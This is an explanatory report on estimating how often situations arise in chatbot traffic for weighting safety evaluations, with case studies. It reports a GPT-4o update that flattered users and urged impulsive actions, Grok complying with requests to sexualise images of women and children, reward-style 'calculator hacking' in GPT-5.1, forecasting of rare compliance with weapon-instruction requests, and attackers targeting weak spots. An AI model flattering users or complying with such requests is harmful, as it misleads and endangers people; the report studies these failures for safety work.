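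A full year of data shows seasonal changes that a single month would miss. Questions about schoolwork rose in late August, dipped at Thanksgiving, fell by half over the winter break and declined again in summer. A developer of a homework assistant with data only from the winter break could double the rate in that data to estimate the rate during term time. A panel follows one group of people, so new users distort the seasonal pattern less than they would in a growing product's logs, although members' habits can still change during the year.

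Search Engine Journal describes a smaller panel from Verso, whose free tool analyses people's ChatGPT histories. Verso stores the imported conversations and licenses them without identifying details. SparkToro, which sells audience research software, analysed 41,961 conversations from 12,321 people between January and October 2026.

SparkToro compared the panel with OpenAI's Signals data for September. The panel had more image requests and how-to questions, while OpenAI's data had more writing and technical help. SparkToro's co-founder Rand Fishkin suggested that OpenAI's figures almost certainly include API requests, but Signals covers only the consumer plans. The differences more likely arise because Signals counts messages worldwide while the panel counts American conversations, and because Verso recorded most of its members on phones.

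Before the analysis, SparkToro removed the 131 heaviest users, about 1% of the panel, who had sent 21% of all prompts. Removing them makes the estimated rate too low for any situation that is more common in heavy users' messages, as emotional reliance on the model may be. If their messages belonged to the situation ten times as often as everyone else's, the overall rate would be 0.21 × 10 + 0.79 = 2.89 times the rate among the remaining members, so the estimate would be about a third of the overall rate.

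The remaining members in the weighted sample sent an average of 9.9 prompts in ten months. OpenAI's 2025 figures imply roughly three messages a day for each weekly user, so the average user sends that many in three or four days. Either the panel consists mostly of very light users or it misses much of its members' activity. SparkToro itself says the panel is better at showing what people ask than how often they use ChatGPT.

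Verso's members were disproportionately young, female and on low incomes, so SparkToro weighted them to match the US Census. But older people make up a larger share of the US population than of ChatGPT's users. According to Pew Research Center's *Appendix* (2026), 44% of American adults use ChatGPT, but only 19% of those aged 65 or over do. That age group is about 23% of adults, so it makes up roughly 0.23 × 19/44, or 10%, of adult users. Weighting to the Census therefore gives it more than twice the weight it should have. This probably matters little for common uses, since the weighting changed no category by more than 1.4 percentage points, but the estimated rate of a rare situation concentrated among older people could be quite wrong.

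How an organisation recruits its panel can also affect the results. In a German panel described in GESIS's *Digital Technologies and Sampling*, people recruited through Meta used ChatGPT somewhat more often than those recruited from ALLBUS, a general population survey.

Weighting by age and sex can't correct for reluctance to share. Suppose people who have had a conversation about suicide are half as likely to join as others of the same age and sex. If such people are rare, their proportion in the panel will be about half the true one, however large the panel is. More generally, if they are $a$ times as likely to join, their proportion in the panel will be about $a$ times the true one.

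Surveys suggest this reluctance could be substantial. In Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026), 18% of American adults said they used chatbots to get health information they were uncomfortable talking about, over half of the 34% who used them for health at all. Imagining the Digital Future's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) quotes people who tell AI about relationship worries and feelings they hide from others. Some of them might let researchers read those conversations, but others would probably decline to join a panel or delete the conversations first.

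### From people who ever do something to a share of traffic

Surveys reach people who would never link an account, but they usually ask whether someone has ever used a chatbot for a purpose, while logs count how often it happens. The two can be connected with

$$p = \frac{u \times k}{n}$$

where $p$ is the share of conversations on a subject, $u$ the share of users who have any such conversation in a given period, $k$ the average number of such conversations among those users, and $n$ the average number of conversations of all kinds per user.

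The Rutgers panel lets us calculate this for health. It has 3.4 million conversations from 65,689 adults, so $n$ is about 52 a year. Health was the main subject of 10.2% of conversations, or about 5.3 per adult, and 49% of adults had at least one, so those who asked about health averaged about 5.3/0.49, or 11, such conversations a year. The true average is probably a little higher, because the 49% also includes people for whom health was only a secondary subject.

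If every conversation had the same 10.2% chance of being about health, more than 99% of people with 52 conversations would have had at least one about health. The actual figure of 49% shows that use is concentrated in part of the panel and that many members have far fewer than 52 conversations. An evaluator therefore can't calculate the number of people from the share of conversations, or the reverse, without knowing how use varies between people.

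Pew's survey shows how large the resulting uncertainty is. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 49% of American adults ever use chatbots, so the 34% who use them for health are about 69% of chatbot users. (The two surveys took place four months apart, so the true share may be somewhat lower.) If chatbot users average 52 conversations a year, health would make up 1.3% of conversations if each health user had one about health, and 33% if each had 25. The panel's figure of 11 health conversations per user gives about 15%. This is higher than the 10.2% in the panel, partly because "ever" covers more than a year and any chatbot.

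OpenAI's own figures add shorter periods. The Independent's *Over 40 million are using ChatGPT for health advice, report finds* gives the number of people who ask about health each day and the share of messages. Becker's Hospital Review's *40 million Americans use ChatGPT for healthcare* gives the weekly figure. (Its headline calls the 40 million Americans, but The Independent gives that number for the whole world.)

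| Measure of health use | Figure |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT messages worldwide | Over 5% |
| Weekly ChatGPT users who ask on a given day (40 million of 800 million) | About 5% |
| Regular ChatGPT users who ask in a given week | 25% |
| Rutgers panel, conversations mainly about health | 10.2% |
| Rutgers panel, people with at least one such conversation in a year | 49% |
| American chatbot users who ever ask | About 69% |

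The daily and weekly figures agree well. If a random 5% of users asked each day, 30% (1 − 0.95⁷) would ask at least once in a week, slightly more than the reported 25%. The difference between 5% of messages and 10.2% of conversations could have several causes, including different countries and definitions. If health conversations were about half as long as others, that would also produce the difference.

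Estimates depend just as much on how a category is defined. When Rutgers University had a classifier check every conversation for health, the share rose to 22%. That figure also includes emotional support, nutrition and fitness, according to *40 مليون رسالة.. ماذا يسأل الناس ChatGPT؟* by the Lebanese broadcaster Al Jadeed. Al Jadeed also reports the researchers' warning that the panel may not represent all American users.

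Surveys can also contradict each other. DHInsights reports that 32% of adults in a poll by KFF, a health research organisation, used chatbots for physical or mental health advice, close to Pew's 34%. But in OpenAI's survey, 60% of American adults said they had used AI tools for healthcare in the past three months, while Pew found that only 49% ever use chatbots at all. OpenAI's question may have covered other tools, or its sample may have included too many AI users. Either way, an evaluator should not multiply OpenAI's 60% by a count of chatbot conversations.

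A small group may account for most of the chatbot use reported in surveys about emotional support. HealthDay's *One-Third Of Young Adults Have Used AI Chatbots For Mental Health Help* (2026) reports that, of 1,500 Americans aged 18 to 24 surveyed, about 34% had used a chatbot for mental health support and 27% had done so in the past month. PhillyVoice's *Young adults who use AI for mental health* (2026) adds that 3.6% did so daily.

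Of 1,000 such people, 36 would be daily users, who together would have 1,080 days of use in a 30-day month. These daily users would account for 82% of all days of use if the other 234 recent users sought support on one day each, and 54% if the others did so on four days each. For comparison, Rutgers classed 20% of the health conversations in its adult panel as emotional support, which is about 4.4% of all the panel's conversations.

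Using a survey figure as a situation rate could badly distort a safety weight. In Verasight's survey *When people use AI for health*, 18% of 353 respondents had used AI for crisis information or safety resources. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The survey figure is 120 times as high, but it can't replace a situation rate for acute self-harm risk because it covers a much longer period and would include someone who once looked up a helpline for a friend.

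### User studies, beta tests and expert forecasts

In *Users’ Prompting Strategies and ChatGPT’s Contextual Adaptation Shape Conversational Information-Seeking Experiences*, Xue, Oh and colleagues (2025) had a nationally representative sample of 937 American adults chat with ChatGPT about controversial and uncontroversial topics. A study like this can show how ordinary people phrase requests and follow up on answers, but not how often they would raise a topic themselves, because the researchers chose the kinds of topic. Its transcripts are more useful for writing test conversations than for setting frequency weights.

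A beta test, in which selected people use a product before its release, lets testers choose their own subjects. For a new product, it may be the only source of data on people using the actual interface and tools. Its main limitation for rare situations is the number of people. In the earlier invented example, 0.2% of users show signs of acute self-harm risk in a month and have five such conversations each. A month-long test with 500 people would include one such person on average, but would have a 37% chance of including none. If each tester had ten conversations, the estimated rate of such conversations would be zero if the test included no such person and 0.1% if it included one. Recruiting more people would improve the estimate much more than asking the same 500 to test more.

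Testers also differ from later users, as InstructGPT's early customers did, and a short test shows only how they use the system at first. Timing matters too, since a July test of a homework assistant would run while most of its users are out of school.

Experts can estimate rates for situations too rare or sensitive for a beta test. A clinician, for example, may know which groups are likely to seek help and in what words. Experts can estimate the parts of a rate more easily than the rate itself. With the formula above, a clinician might estimate that 0.2% of users will show signs of acute risk and have five such conversations each, while the product team estimates ten conversations per user overall. Together, these estimates give 0.2% × 5/10 = 0.1% of conversations. Each expert should give a best guess and a range before the group discusses the question, so that one confident person doesn't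 influence all the answers.

The WildChat test doesn't measure the accuracy of beta tests or expert forecasts, so a developer has to measure it separately. The developer can ask the experts to also forecast the rates of several common uses that will soon be known, such as the share of next month's use that is schoolwork or coding. If their forecasts are typically off by a factor of three, the developer should assume at least that much error for rare situations. If the forecasts are consistently twice the actual rates, the developer can halve them. A beta test can be checked the same way once the product has been out for a few weeks, though by then the comparison is mainly useful for planning the next test.

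### Combining several biased sources

A simple average treats every source as equally reliable and hides the disagreement between them. It is better to give each estimate $x_i$ an error factor $F_i$, so that the true rate plausibly lies between $x_i/F_i$ and $x_i \times F_i$. The factor should cover both sampling error and bias. Averaging the logarithms then treats an estimate that is three times too high like one that is three times too low:

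$$\ln \hat{r} = \frac{\sum_i w_i \ln x_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{(\ln F_i)^2}$$

If the errors are independent, the combined factor $F$ follows from $\ln F = 1/\sqrt{\sum_i w_i}$.

Comparisons with published log data can suggest how large the error factors should be. Coding was three to five times as common in the public chat data as in ChatGPT's recent traffic. The differences were smaller for the panels. Writing made up 12.7% of Verso's conversations and 21% of ChatGPT requests, a factor of 1.7. Health made up 10.2% of Rutgers conversations and about 5% of ChatGPT messages, a factor of two. Differences in definition and unit account for part of these gaps, but an outside evaluator faces the same differences. Rare and sensitive situations need larger factors than common ones.

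In an invented example, an evaluator finds signs of acute self-harm risk in 75 of every 100,000 panel conversations. The evaluator assumes that people in such distress are half as likely as others to join the panel, and so doubles the estimate to 150 per 100,000. An evaluator who knows the direction of a bias should correct the estimate itself, then use the error factor to cover uncertainty about the size of the correction.

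| Source | Estimate per 100,000 conversations | Error factor | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public chat data | 60 | 5 | 12–300 |
| Panel, after correction | 150 | 3 | 50–450 |
| Survey, with an assumed number of conversations per person | 200 | 6 | 33–1,200 |

The combined estimate is 126 per 100,000. If the sources' errors are independent, the uncertainty factor is about 2.2 and the range is 56 to 283. But independence is unlikely, because people who hide their distress may avoid public datasets and panels and also deny it in surveys. A cautious evaluator would use the smallest factor of any single source, three, and report a range of 42 to 378.

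Two opt-in panels should usually count as one source, since they may agree because the same people stayed out of both. Experts who have already seen the panel's results don't provide independent evidence either. If two ranges don't overlap, the sources probably define the situation differently, and the evaluator should find the difference before averaging them, as with the Rutgers figures of 10.2% and 22% for health.

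With the severities and other rates from the running example, self-harm risk would get about 340 of the 10,000 labels at a rate of 42 per 100,000 and about 2,400 at a rate of 378. A second opt-in panel would probably narrow this range very little. Surveying people about how many such conversations they had in the past month could help more, because it would replace the assumed number behind the least certain of the three estimates.

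## Estimating situations that have no history

A situation can be missing from the data for two reasons. It may already occur, but so rarely that the sample happened to miss it. Or it may depend on a tool, audience or habit that did not exist during the period the data cover. Statistical methods can estimate something about rare situations, because an old sample contains indirect evidence of what it missed. For situations that could not yet occur, a developer has to rely on data from other launches and from the first users of the new product.

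### How much of the traffic the sample missed

The unseen mass is the total probability of all kinds of conversation that have not yet appeared in the sample. The usual estimate comes from the mathematicians Alan Turing and I. J. Good. If $n$ is the number of conversations and $N_1$ the number of kinds that appear exactly once, then

$$\text{unseen mass} \approx \frac{N_1}{n}$$

If 4,000 kinds of conversation, called singletons, each appear exactly once in 1,000,000 conversations, the unseen mass is about 0.4%. So about four of the next 1,000 conversations will be of a kind the developer has never seen.

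To see why this works, suppose we remove one conversation at random from the sample of a million. If it was a singleton, the remaining 999,999 contain no other conversation of its kind. Since 4,000 of the million are singletons, this happens 0.4% of the time, and the next conversation to arrive should be of a new kind about as often.

The result is a total for all the unseen kinds together. A kind that made up even 0.01% of traffic would have appeared about 100 times in the sample, so the 0.4% must be spread over many rarer kinds, at least several hundred of them. The estimate doesn't identify these kinds or divide the total among them, so it can't provide a frequency weight for any single situation. It also doesn't show how severe a failure would be in any of them, and most may be as harmless as questions about obscure board games.

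A developer can also read the singletons and apply the same calculation to any group of kinds that reviewers can recognise, such as those in which a failure could injure somebody. If 40 of the 4,000 singletons belong to that group, its unseen kinds make up about 40 in a million conversations, or 4 per 100,000. The developer could reserve some labels for the group as a whole and use them for any new members that turn up.

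The estimate depends heavily on how a kind is defined. If every distinct text counts as its own kind, almost every conversation is a singleton and the estimated unseen mass is close to 100%. If a clustering method puts every conversation into some large cluster, there are no singletons, and the estimate is zero no matter how many new uses arrive. Sorting errors can also inflate the estimate. A model that gives one conversation in 1,000 a wrong and unique description would create 1,000 false singletons, a quarter of the 4,000.

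### Failures too rare to appear in a test

Sometimes a developer knows the situation but has never seen the model fail in it. The rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate, but it treats all queries alike and uses only whether each reply was good or bad. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each query by measuring how close the model comes to failing on it.

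A query's elicitation probability is the probability that the model's reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. If a model complies with a dangerous request once in 1,000 times, that request's elicitation probability is 0.001, and someone who samples one reply will almost certainly see a refusal. Most of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, and a larger deployment will include queries with even higher ones.

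To forecast how extreme, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability $p$ into a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$. They then use a result from extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values. For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of queries that score above $\psi$ approaches a straight line when $\psi$ is high:

$$\log S(\psi) = a\psi + b$$

They fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test set. The highest score expected among $n$ queries is roughly the score that a fraction $1/n$ of queries exceed. They therefore set $S(\psi) = 1/n$ and solve for $\psi$, which gives a forecast of $-(\log n + b)/a$. The forecast rises with $n$ because the slope $a$ is negative.

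In a hypothetical test of 1,000 queries, the tenth-highest elicitation probability is $10^{-6}$ and the highest is $10^{-4}$. These are roughly what to expect from the worst query in 100 and the worst in 1,000. The exponent's magnitude falls by a third, from 6 to 4, when the number of queries grows tenfold. If $\psi$ follows a straight line, the magnitude falls by a third of its current value with each further tenfold increase.

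| Queries | Highest elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.000001 | Test |
| 1,000 | 0.0001 | Test |
| 10,000 | 0.002 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 0.017 | Forecast |

The situation rate determines $n$. If a product has 100 million conversations a month and the developer estimates that dangerous biology comes up in 10 of every 100,000, the developer will expect 10,000 such conversations a month. If that estimate is ten times too low, there will be 100,000, and the worst query will be about eight times as likely to get a harmful answer as the developer expected.

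Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. For each substance, a language model wrote 100,000 queries. They used up to 1,000 of these to predict the highest elicitation probability among as many as 90,000 others. They mostly measured the probability that a model would produce one fixed sentence of instructions, which takes much less computing than sampling many replies.

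When forecasts for 90,000 queries were based on 900, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all settings. The average error was a factor of about 50, so the remaining forecasts must have missed by factors in the thousands. The probabilities were mostly tiny, and the average absolute error was below 0.02. The straight-line method did better than a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores and extrapolates. The baseline's average error was a factor of about 250, and it underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight-line method. Underestimates matter for safety because they can lead a developer to release a model that it would otherwise have fixed.

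The team also ran a smaller test that is closer to practice. It sampled at least 100 replies per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and checked whether they contained a key term from the instructions. The average error was a factor of 1.5. The forecasts were also right 75% of the time about when some query would produce such a reply with a probability above 50%.

These results all assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. That was true in the misuse tests because the same model wrote both sets from the same instruction. Jones and colleagues changed only the number of queries. They suggest building test sets from past usage or small beta tests, but note that this doesn't account for changes over time. They also note that users may apply a model in new settings and adversaries may adapt to it.

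Later work keeps the assumption. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also uses extreme value theory to forecast the worst query, and tests its forecast on 309 harmful requests with 25 paraphrases each. It randomly assigns 30% of these 7,725 queries to evaluation and 70% to the imagined deployment. Paraphrases of the same request could therefore end up in both sets, which would make the sets even more alike than separate samples of users' messages. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) applies the straight-line method outside language models, and fine-tunes a model so that forecasts of its worst failures become more accurate. A developer can use such forecasts for a familiar situation whose users behave as before, but not to estimate how often a new situation will come up.

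### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025 and monitored use for two days. It changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April, and on Monday it began returning to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

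The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. Ratings also implicitly weight each situation by how often people press a button in it rather than by how often it occurs.

OpenAI's tests before the release generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but no deployment test tracked it, and the company's research on emotional reliance was not yet part of the release process. OpenAI decided to launch based on the users' reactions.

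OpenAI said one of its biggest lessons was how many people had begun to use ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice", a use it had seen less of even a year earlier. That use had not been a primary focus of its safety work. The situation did have a history, because conversations about personal decisions were already in the logs, and a monthly count would have shown them growing. OpenAI doesn't report whether anyone made such a count.

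It was harder to predict how often the updated model would encourage a bad decision, because old logs contained none of its replies. But OpenAI could have replayed old requests for personal advice with the new model and graded the replies for sycophancy. Williams and colleagues later showed that replaying conversations can reveal a new failure in a familiar situation. They tested their automated audit retrospectively and found that it would have caught calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 before release. OpenAI could plausibly have forecast both the situation rate and a rough failure rate for the sycophantic update if it had put sycophancy on the list of things to count.

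Examining single replies would have revealed only part of the harm. Neither replaying a message nor monitoring traffic for two days can measure how weeks of agreement affect someone. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how users' interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time.

### The Grok image edits

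Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has a public account on the social network X. Users can reply to somebody's photo and ask Grok to alter it, and Grok posts the result publicly. At the end of December 2025, huge numbers of users began asking it to undress women and children in photos or put them in bikinis.

*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a *New York Times* article, reports counts of the images Grok posted on X, based on data from Tweet Binder, a company that collects X posts. Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. It posted more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, about 14 times as many.

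Three groups estimated how many of the images were sexualised. Conger and colleagues used one AI model to find images of women and another to judge whether they were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, took a random sample and scaled the results up to about 4.6 million images. It counted images of people in a sexual position, in underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. In *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the research group AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) used a model to detect people in minimal clothing and checked 100 images by hand.

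| Estimate | Images examined | Period | Share sexualised | Scaled-up total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 | 1–7 January | At least 41% (women only) | 1.8 million |
| CCDH | 20,000 | 29 December–8 January | 65% (anyone) | 3.0 million |
| Bouchaud | 20,000 | 25 December–1 January | 53% (anyone) | None |

Much of the disagreement comes from the definitions. In Bouchaud's sample, 81% of the people in minimal clothing were women, so women in minimal clothing account for about 43% of all images. That is close to the 41% that Conger and colleagues report for women.

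The estimate for children is less certain. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives CCDH's figures, 101 images in the sample and 23,338 in total. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. But in a set of 20,000 images, Bouchaud manually checked those that a model had flagged as showing people aged 18 or under, and found 30 of young women or girls in minimal clothing. At that rate the total would be about 7,000. The periods and methods differ, and the model may have missed some children, so the choice of definition and classifier probably matters more than the sample size.

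These percentages are shares of the images that Grok posted publicly, so they can't be used directly as situation rates for all of Grok's traffic. Bouchaud also examined 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok and found that at least a quarter asked for an image. If 53% of those requests led to a picture of someone in minimal clothing, then about one mention in eight produced such a picture. None of these counts include Grok's app and website, where people can make images in private.

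xAI had plenty of warning about this kind of request. Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, in *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, a *Washington Post* investigation, quote a person who worked with Grok's image generator and often encountered requests to undress someone from the spring of 2025. This person estimated that Grok complied about 90% of the time. The news site 404 Media reported on the behaviour in May 2025, in an article that *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) cites, and a post about it in June got more than 27 million views. Safety teams at X repeatedly warned managers that the tools could produce illegal sexual images.

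In December, X gave everyone with an account access to the editing tools. xAI could have forecast from the earlier requests and the planned change in access that sexualised edits would increase. It could hardly have forecast a 14-fold increase in images within days, or when it would happen. The figures from the nine days before 31 December did not reflect Musk's post or the imitation that followed. Bouchaud found that 95% of mentions of Grok were replies to other posts, so users could see one another's requests and copy them. According to The Week's *Why X faces UK ban over Grok deepfake nudes* (2026), *The Guardian* counted up to 6,000 bikini requests an hour by the end of the first week of January.

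Even so, xAI didn't need an accurate forecast to decide that the problem deserved attention. If Grok complied with 90% of requests to undress people, nearly every such request caused harm, and the rate from the spring would already have justified many labels or a block on the feature. An accurate forecast would have been more useful for judging how urgent the work was.

British law already requires platforms to update their risk assessment before making a significant change to their service (Mann, 2026, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*). Ofcom, the British communications regulator, is still deciding whether X complied with its duties. The EU also requires very large platforms to assess such risks, but Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a potential risk. One report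 classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

### Why old traffic can't supply the number

Like reweighting and replayed conversations, the Good–Turing estimate and the straight line of Jones and colleagues cannot estimate how common a use will become once a launch makes it possible. The logs from before the launch would look the same whether that use later made up 0.01% of conversations or 5%. Good–Turing estimates the share of unseen kinds in the traffic that produced the sample, so an unseen mass of 0.4% in November does not limit the share of new uses in January. The straight line extrapolates only to more queries of the same sort.

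In the Grok case the logs did contain the use, though under different conditions of access. It helps to write the number of cases as a product:

$$\text{cases} = \text{people with access} \times \text{share who try it} \times \text{requests per person}$$

A developer knows how many people will get access because it makes that decision itself. Its logs show what share of the people given access earlier used it, and how many requests they made per person. Publicity and imitation can change both figures, so the developer needs evidence from a launch where people could imitate each other.

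### Comparing similar launches

A developer can list earlier launches, its own and others', that gave users a similar new ability. For each one, it records how common the relevant use was before the launch and some weeks after, then divides the second rate by the first. Multiplying the current rate by the smallest and largest of these ratios gives a range for the rate after the new launch.

If the new launch is no more unusual than the earlier ones, the chance that its factor falls between the lowest and highest of $k$ earlier factors is $(k-1)/(k+1)$. This chance is a third with two earlier launches, 80% with nine, and 95% with 39. The chance that the new factor is higher than all the earlier ones is $1/(k+1)$, or one in ten with nine launches. Few developers have nine good comparisons, so they should usually estimate a wider range than the one they have observed.

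A list of launches compiled from news reports would make the factors too high, because the launches that reach the news tend to be those where use rose sharply. A company's own list is better if it includes launches where use rose little. The factors also have to measure the same quantity as the weights. Grok's factor of 14 is for the number of images posted in nine days, whereas a frequency weight requires the change in a share of traffic over the period in which the weight will apply.

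### Counting at each stage of a release

In a staged release, a developer gives the new model or tool to a small share of users, counts what they do with it, and then extends access in steps. Each stage provides data on real use of the new product, which no earlier source could. OpenAI ran a small stage before the sycophantic update when it tested the model on some of its users. But it looked at ratings, preferences and patterns of use, and a flattering model can do well on all of these. A stage produces a situation rate or a failure rate only if someone classifies the conversations.

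A first stage limited to 1% of users would probably have been large enough to reveal the problem. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put the number of weekly users at 500 million, so that stage would have included about 5 million people. After the full release, OpenAI saw within a weekend that something was wrong.

The company has since said it will sometimes add an "alpha" phase, in which interested users try a model before launch and give direct feedback. These volunteers can describe problems that nobody thought to measure, but their conversations are a poor basis for estimating how often a situation occurs, for the same reasons as those of other opt-in groups. The developer should choose users at random for that estimate.

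A stage may still give too low a rate. Early users need time to discover what a tool can do, and a habit that people copy from each other may not spread while only 1% of them have access. If X had first opened Grok's editing tools to 1% of accounts, a count would have shown that people asked for images of people undressed and that Grok complied, but it might have missed most of the later growth. The developer should therefore keep each stage open long enough to see whether the rate per user is still rising, and add a margin to the estimate for the difference between the stage and the full release.

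### A range in the running example

Suppose the developer in the running example plans to add an image editor. The new situation is a request to undress a real person in a photo, with a severity of 1,000, the same as for acute self-harm risk. In the current logs, 5 of every 100,000 conversations contain such a request, which the model can't yet fulfil. After nine comparable launches, the newly possible use became 1 to 100 times as common, with a median of 10. The developer's best guess is therefore 50 per 100,000, with a range of 5 to 500.

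In a week with 1% of users, the developer finds 40 cases in 50,000 conversations, or 80 per 100,000. Sampling error gives a range of about 57 to 109, but the developer allows a factor of three either way because later users may behave differently. In a second stage with 10% of users, the developer finds 600 cases in 500,000 conversations, or 120 per 100,000. The developer then reduces the factor to two because this group has had more opportunity to find and share the new use.

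| Evidence | Best guess per 100,000 | Range | Labels at the best guess | Labels across the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logs and nine earlier launches | 50 | 5–500 | 372 | 38–2,786 |
| Stage with 1% of users | 80 | 27–240 | 582 | 204–1,564 |
| Stage with 10% of users | 120 | 60–240 | 848 | 443–1,564 |

The last two columns use rate times severity. The severities and other rates are unchanged, except that ordinary tasks make up slightly less of the traffic. Before the release, the developer would give the new situation 38 labels at the bottom of the range and 2,786 at the top. With only a single guess of 372, the developer would not see that the situation might need more than seven times as many.

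The developer can also use the range to decide which labels are safe to assign early. Even at 500 per 100,000, the four older situations together would get about 7,210 labels, including 5,573 for dangerous biology. The developer can assign those before the launch, along with the minimum of 38 for the new situation, and hold back the remaining 2,750 or so until the first stage provides a count.

A stage of 50,000 conversations is large enough here because even the lowest rate in the range would produce two or three cases on average. It would be too small for a new use that comes up once per 100,000 conversations, because it would have a 61% chance of containing no cases. If a use that rare is severe enough to matter, the developer should keep the pre-launch range until a larger stage has produced enough conversations to narrow it.

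## When users seek out rare inputs on purpose

Most people ask a model about things they need. Someone worried about a medicine dose will ask about it whether or not the model handles such questions well, so a developer can estimate how often the question comes up. An adversarial user chooses inputs because the model is likely to fail on them, and the model tends to be weak where it has had few labels. Giving a situation few labels because it is rare may therefore give adversarial users a reason to bring it about more often.

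### Two requests and 1,000 labels

Suppose complying with either of two dangerous kinds of request, A and B, would do equal harm. Ordinary users, meaning people who want one of the two for its own sake, make requests of kind A 100 times per million conversations and kind B once. The developer has 1,000 labels. After $n$ labels on one kind of request, the failure rate on that kind is $5/n$, so it is 5% after 100 labels and 1% after 500.

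| Division of labels | Labels for A and B | Failure rate on A | Failure rate on B | Ordinary users' failures per million conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the rate | 990 and 10 | 0.5% | 50% | 1.01 |
| By the square root of the rate | 909 and 91 | 0.55% | 5.5% | 0.61 |
| Equal | 500 and 500 | 1% | 1% | 1.01 |

With this formula for the failure rate, the square-root division gives ordinary users the fewest failures possible. The equal division gives them about two thirds more, which is no more than the proportional division gives them, but nearly all of these failures come from requests for A.

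An attacker who would accept either A or B will ask for whichever fails more often. The next table shows this attacker's chance of succeeding at least once, if tries are independent.

| Division of labels | One try | Ten tries | 100 tries | Tries needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the rate | 50% | 99.9% | Almost 100% | 5 |
| By the square root of the rate | 5.5% | 43% | 99.7% | 53 |
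| Equal | 1% | 10% | 63% | 299 |

Real attackers may do better, because they can learn from each refusal. None of the three divisions stops a patient attacker, but the equal division requires about 60 times as many attempts as the proportional one.

### The dispute over terrorism risk

Terrorism analysts argued about the same problem in the years after the September 2001 attacks. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) set priorities using the formula risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence. Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that it succeeds, and consequence is the damage it does. These correspond to the situation rate, failure rate and severity in the formula for expected harm.

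In *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, Cox (2008) objected that the formula leaves out correlations between the three factors and can't show how to divide defensive resources well. He argued that assigning a probability directly to an intelligent opponent's actions can give ambiguous or mistaken results. He proposed instead a two-level model in which the defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then chooses a defence with those responses in mind.

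The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) reached a similar view of the formula. It found that the department's models for earthquakes, floods and hurricanes, which multiply the same three factors, were near the state of the art, but it judged the multiplication inadequate for terrorism. Analysts could in principle estimate probabilities that reflect the links between the factors and still multiply them, but this wouldn't capture feedback, where a decision that changes one factor also changes the others. The review still recommended threat, vulnerability and consequence as headings for thinking about risk.

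The committee also reported that the Federal Emergency Management Agency had cut the weight of threat from 0.20 to 0.10 in some grant programmes, so that its priorities would depend less on assumptions about future attacks. A lower weight limits the damage from a bad estimate but doesn't make the estimate more accurate.

Ezell and colleagues (2010) defended assigning probabilities to attackers' actions. They argued that every probability depends on what the analyst currently knows, whether it concerns terrorism, natural hazards or engineered systems. Brown and Cox (2011) replied with a series of counterexamples in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*.

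In one example, experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood, and the attacker learns the ranking. He carries out the third, because the defender may be ready for the top two and the bottom two would probably fail. The ranking is then wrong because he learned it. In another example, the attacker doesn't know what will work and copies whatever the experts rank as most likely to succeed, so even a random ranking would come true.

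Keeping the estimates secret does not solve the problem, because the attacker can also do research. Brown and Cox imagine two attacks, X and Y, each of which would kill a million people if it succeeded. Both sides initially believe that X has a 30% chance of success and Y has a 60% chance. The defender can protect one target heavily, which cuts the deaths there to 100,000, or protect both lightly, which cuts the deaths to 200,000 at either target. On these figures the attacker should choose Y, so the defender should protect Y.

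But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether Y would work. There is a 60% chance that it would, in which case he attacks Y. Otherwise he switches to X, which succeeds 30% of the time. Protecting only Y saves an expected 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives. Protecting both saves 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000.

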